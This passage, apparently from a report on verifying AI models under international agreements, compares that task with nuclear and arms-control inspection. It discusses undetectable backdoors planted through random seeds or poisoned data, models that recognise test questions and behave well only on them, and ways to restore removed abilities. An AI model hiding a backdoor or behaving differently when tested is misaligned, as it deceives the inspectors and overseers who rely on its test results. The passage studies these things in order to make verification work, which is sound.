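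Their other result is more worrying for inspectors, because it applies even when the bank has the weights and the training data. The developer follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the method's random numbers. The proof covers two simple kinds of model, and nobody has shown that it extends to today's large language models. Like most modern encryption, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time.

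Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, went further by showing how to plant a backdoor in a class of networks that can have many layers. The first layer must consist of fixed random numbers, the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. The backdoor lets the developer find, for any input, a very different one that the model treats as almost the same.

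Networks of this class built by honest developers contain such pairs too, but nobody can find them with a realistic amount of computing. The dishonest developer knows where the pairs are, having chosen the random numbers in the first layer to fit them. Even with unlimited computing, an inspector could not reliably tell from the weights whether the developer was honest.

Several partial solutions exist. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that if the backdoor depends on the random numbers, someone other than the developer could supply them. Choi and colleagues' method for checking training already takes the starting weights from a hash of the data, which leaves the developer much less freedom. But this works only if the agreed training method is harmless and inspectors can verify the whole training run, which takes extra computing.

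A second answer applies when the developer plants the backdoor by mislabelling examples in the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that if a model can learn a secret rule from examples, an inspector with as many examples can learn it too by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a rule was either simple enough for both the model and the inspector to learn, or too hard for either. However, the inspector needs examples of the secret signal, which would usually come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating an incident. The result also doesn't cover backdoors that a developer plants directly in the weights or through the random numbers.

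Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To add x and y, a user picks a random number u and asks the program for x + u, then y − u, and then the sum of those two answers. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result. A fault that affects only a few inputs will then rarely change the result. The paper's proofs require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, so the method does not obviously extend to writing computer code or giving advice. It would also be more useful to a country protecting itself from a model it had bought than to one inspecting a rival's model.

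The most direct answer would be to build something like a bomb bay into the model. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates the knowledge behind a dangerous ability in a small group of weights during training. The developer can then delete those weights to make a second version of the model without the ability. If the developer declared which weights these were, inspectors could confirm that they were missing, which would be close to a functionally related observable difference. Inspectors would still have to test whether the remaining weights held some of the ability, and whether fine-tuning could restore it.

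For now, inspectors would have to rely mainly on testing how a model behaves, which gives misleading results if the model can recognise a test. Kaneko lists earlier backdoors triggered by sentence structure, writing style or statistical patterns in the text. Test questions may also have a recognisable style, so a dishonest developer could train a model to behave well whenever a prompt has that style. A model might also learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

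When a model recognises test questions and behaves well on them, the effect is the same as leaving false answers out of a log. If a model breaks a rule in 1 per cent of ordinary requests, 300 test questions have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. That chance falls to about 26 per cent if the model recognises 90 per cent of the questions and behaves well on those.

Inspectors could examine a random sample of the model's logged answers to real users instead of writing special questions. The model would have had no test to recognise when it wrote those answers. The sample would have to stay in a trusted cluster to protect users' privacy. It would show how the model had behaved so far, but the log might never include a case involving a rule that matters only in a war or some other rare emergency.

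### The same weights with new abilities

A model can gain a new ability while its hash still matches. O'Brien and colleagues demonstrated this with their filtered models. They wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked each one with and without a passage that contained the answer. When given the passage, the models could use knowledge they had never learned. A search tool could supply such passages automatically, without any change to the weights.

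More computing at run time can have a similar effect. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in only 5 per cent of its attempts, but a separate program can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, 60 of them give a

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

chance of success. Inspectors who let the model try once would conclude that it could rarely solve the problem, and would be wrong about what its owner could do with it.

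A developer could respond by declaring the whole system that users deal with, including the standing instructions, the tools, the databases the model can search and the most computing it may use on one request. In nuclear safeguards, the design information for an enrichment plant similarly covers how the operator runs the centrifuges as well as how they are built. An inspector could then test the model with its declared tools and at its declared computing limit.

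Keeping the declaration current would take a lot of work, because developers can change instructions and tools whenever they like. Declaring limits might be more practical than declaring exact contents. SALT II did this for cruise missiles by counting each bomber as carrying the largest load that any aircraft of its type could carry. Inspectors could likewise judge a model by the strongest system its developer is allowed to build around it. The developer might object that its ordinary service is much weaker, just as a country could have objected that its bombers carried fewer missiles than the treaty counted.

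A filtered model may make this kind of inspection easier. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive knowledge in a separate database and let the model search it only in trusted users' sessions. The dangerous ability would then depend on that database, which inspectors could identify and whose use they could log. This is useful only while the company controls the model, because someone who had the weights could connect them to another source of the same knowledge.

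Further training can also reduce a model's ability to use dangerous material it finds in a passage. O'Brien and colleagues had some success when they combined this with filtering, but none of the defences they tried withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage that contained the answer. Declaring the whole system therefore helps with a service that runs in a monitored data centre, but much less with a copy that someone runs elsewhere.

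Scher and Thiergart raise the more ambitious possibility of developers building AI systems that refuse to help break international agreements, whatever tools or instructions they have. They think a few years of research would probably make this feasible for systems like those of 2024, but might not be enough for more capable ones. The rule would also be stored in the weights, so the owner could try to remove it by fine-tuning, like any other restriction.

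### Where the difference is one of degree

Nuclear and military equipment can also be easier to change than the comparison implies. Iran says it altered the connections at Fordow on the day inspectors left, and the US Air Force described the B-52H conversion as relatively easy to reverse. Governments still thought both were worth checking, which suggests a restriction can be useful even if the owner could undo it quickly.

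| Object | Undoing the restriction once | Doing it again for another unit | What inspectors might find afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 silo | Breaking out concrete and building a new missile | The same work and another missile | Rubble, a missing ring and a missile factory at work |
| B-52H | About $150,000 | About $150,000 | The refitted parts |
| Fordow cascades | Altered pipework, in less than a day by Iran's account | More pipework and another set of centrifuges | Changed pipes and particles |
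| Filtered model with 6.9 billion weights | Less than $100, by Maiwald and colleagues' estimate | Almost nothing | Possibly nothing, if the owner deletes the file |

AI models are much cheaper and faster to change than bombers or enrichment plants, but the difference is one of degree. Restoring a B-52H costs about $150,000, roughly 1,500 times as much as restoring the filtered model, but either sum is trivial for a government. Russia's assurance therefore came mainly from its right to keep inspecting the aircraft, and a rival would likewise need continuous monitoring to be assured about a model. Random visits are useless against a change that takes one hour, but 12 visits a year would also have missed a one-day change at Fordow about 97 per cent of the time.

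Changes to an AI system that need no new weights closely resemble changes in what an operator feeds into a centrifuge or which missiles a crew loads onto a B-52. Inspectors dealt with the changes to centrifuges and bombers by looking at how the owner used the equipment, or by counting it at its maximum capacity.

Hidden functions are a harder case. Negotiators often struggled with weapons that differed only in wiring or software, such as the launchers in Romania. The obstacle was usually access. An American engineer knew which parts a Tomahawk needed, and a Russian engineer could have looked for them if the United States had let him in. With a model, even the developer may not know which weights a function depends on. This gap in knowledge would narrow if developers learned to confine a dangerous ability to a part of the model they could remove, but the backdoor proofs suggest that it may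 never close completely, at least for some kinds of network.

Copying has no real counterpart in the nuclear cases. A state that wanted a second Fordow had to build another hall and make thousands more centrifuges, and a state that wanted another nuclear bomber had to build or convert an aircraft. Each step took time and gave other countries another chance to notice. The owner of an AI model can copy it in minutes, and the original looks the same afterward.

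The closest precedent is SALT II, which counted launchers because satellites could not see the missiles inside. Chips are the nearest AI equivalent to launchers. But a spare missile was expensive to build and a launcher usually took time to reload, whereas a data centre can switch from one set of weights to another almost at once.
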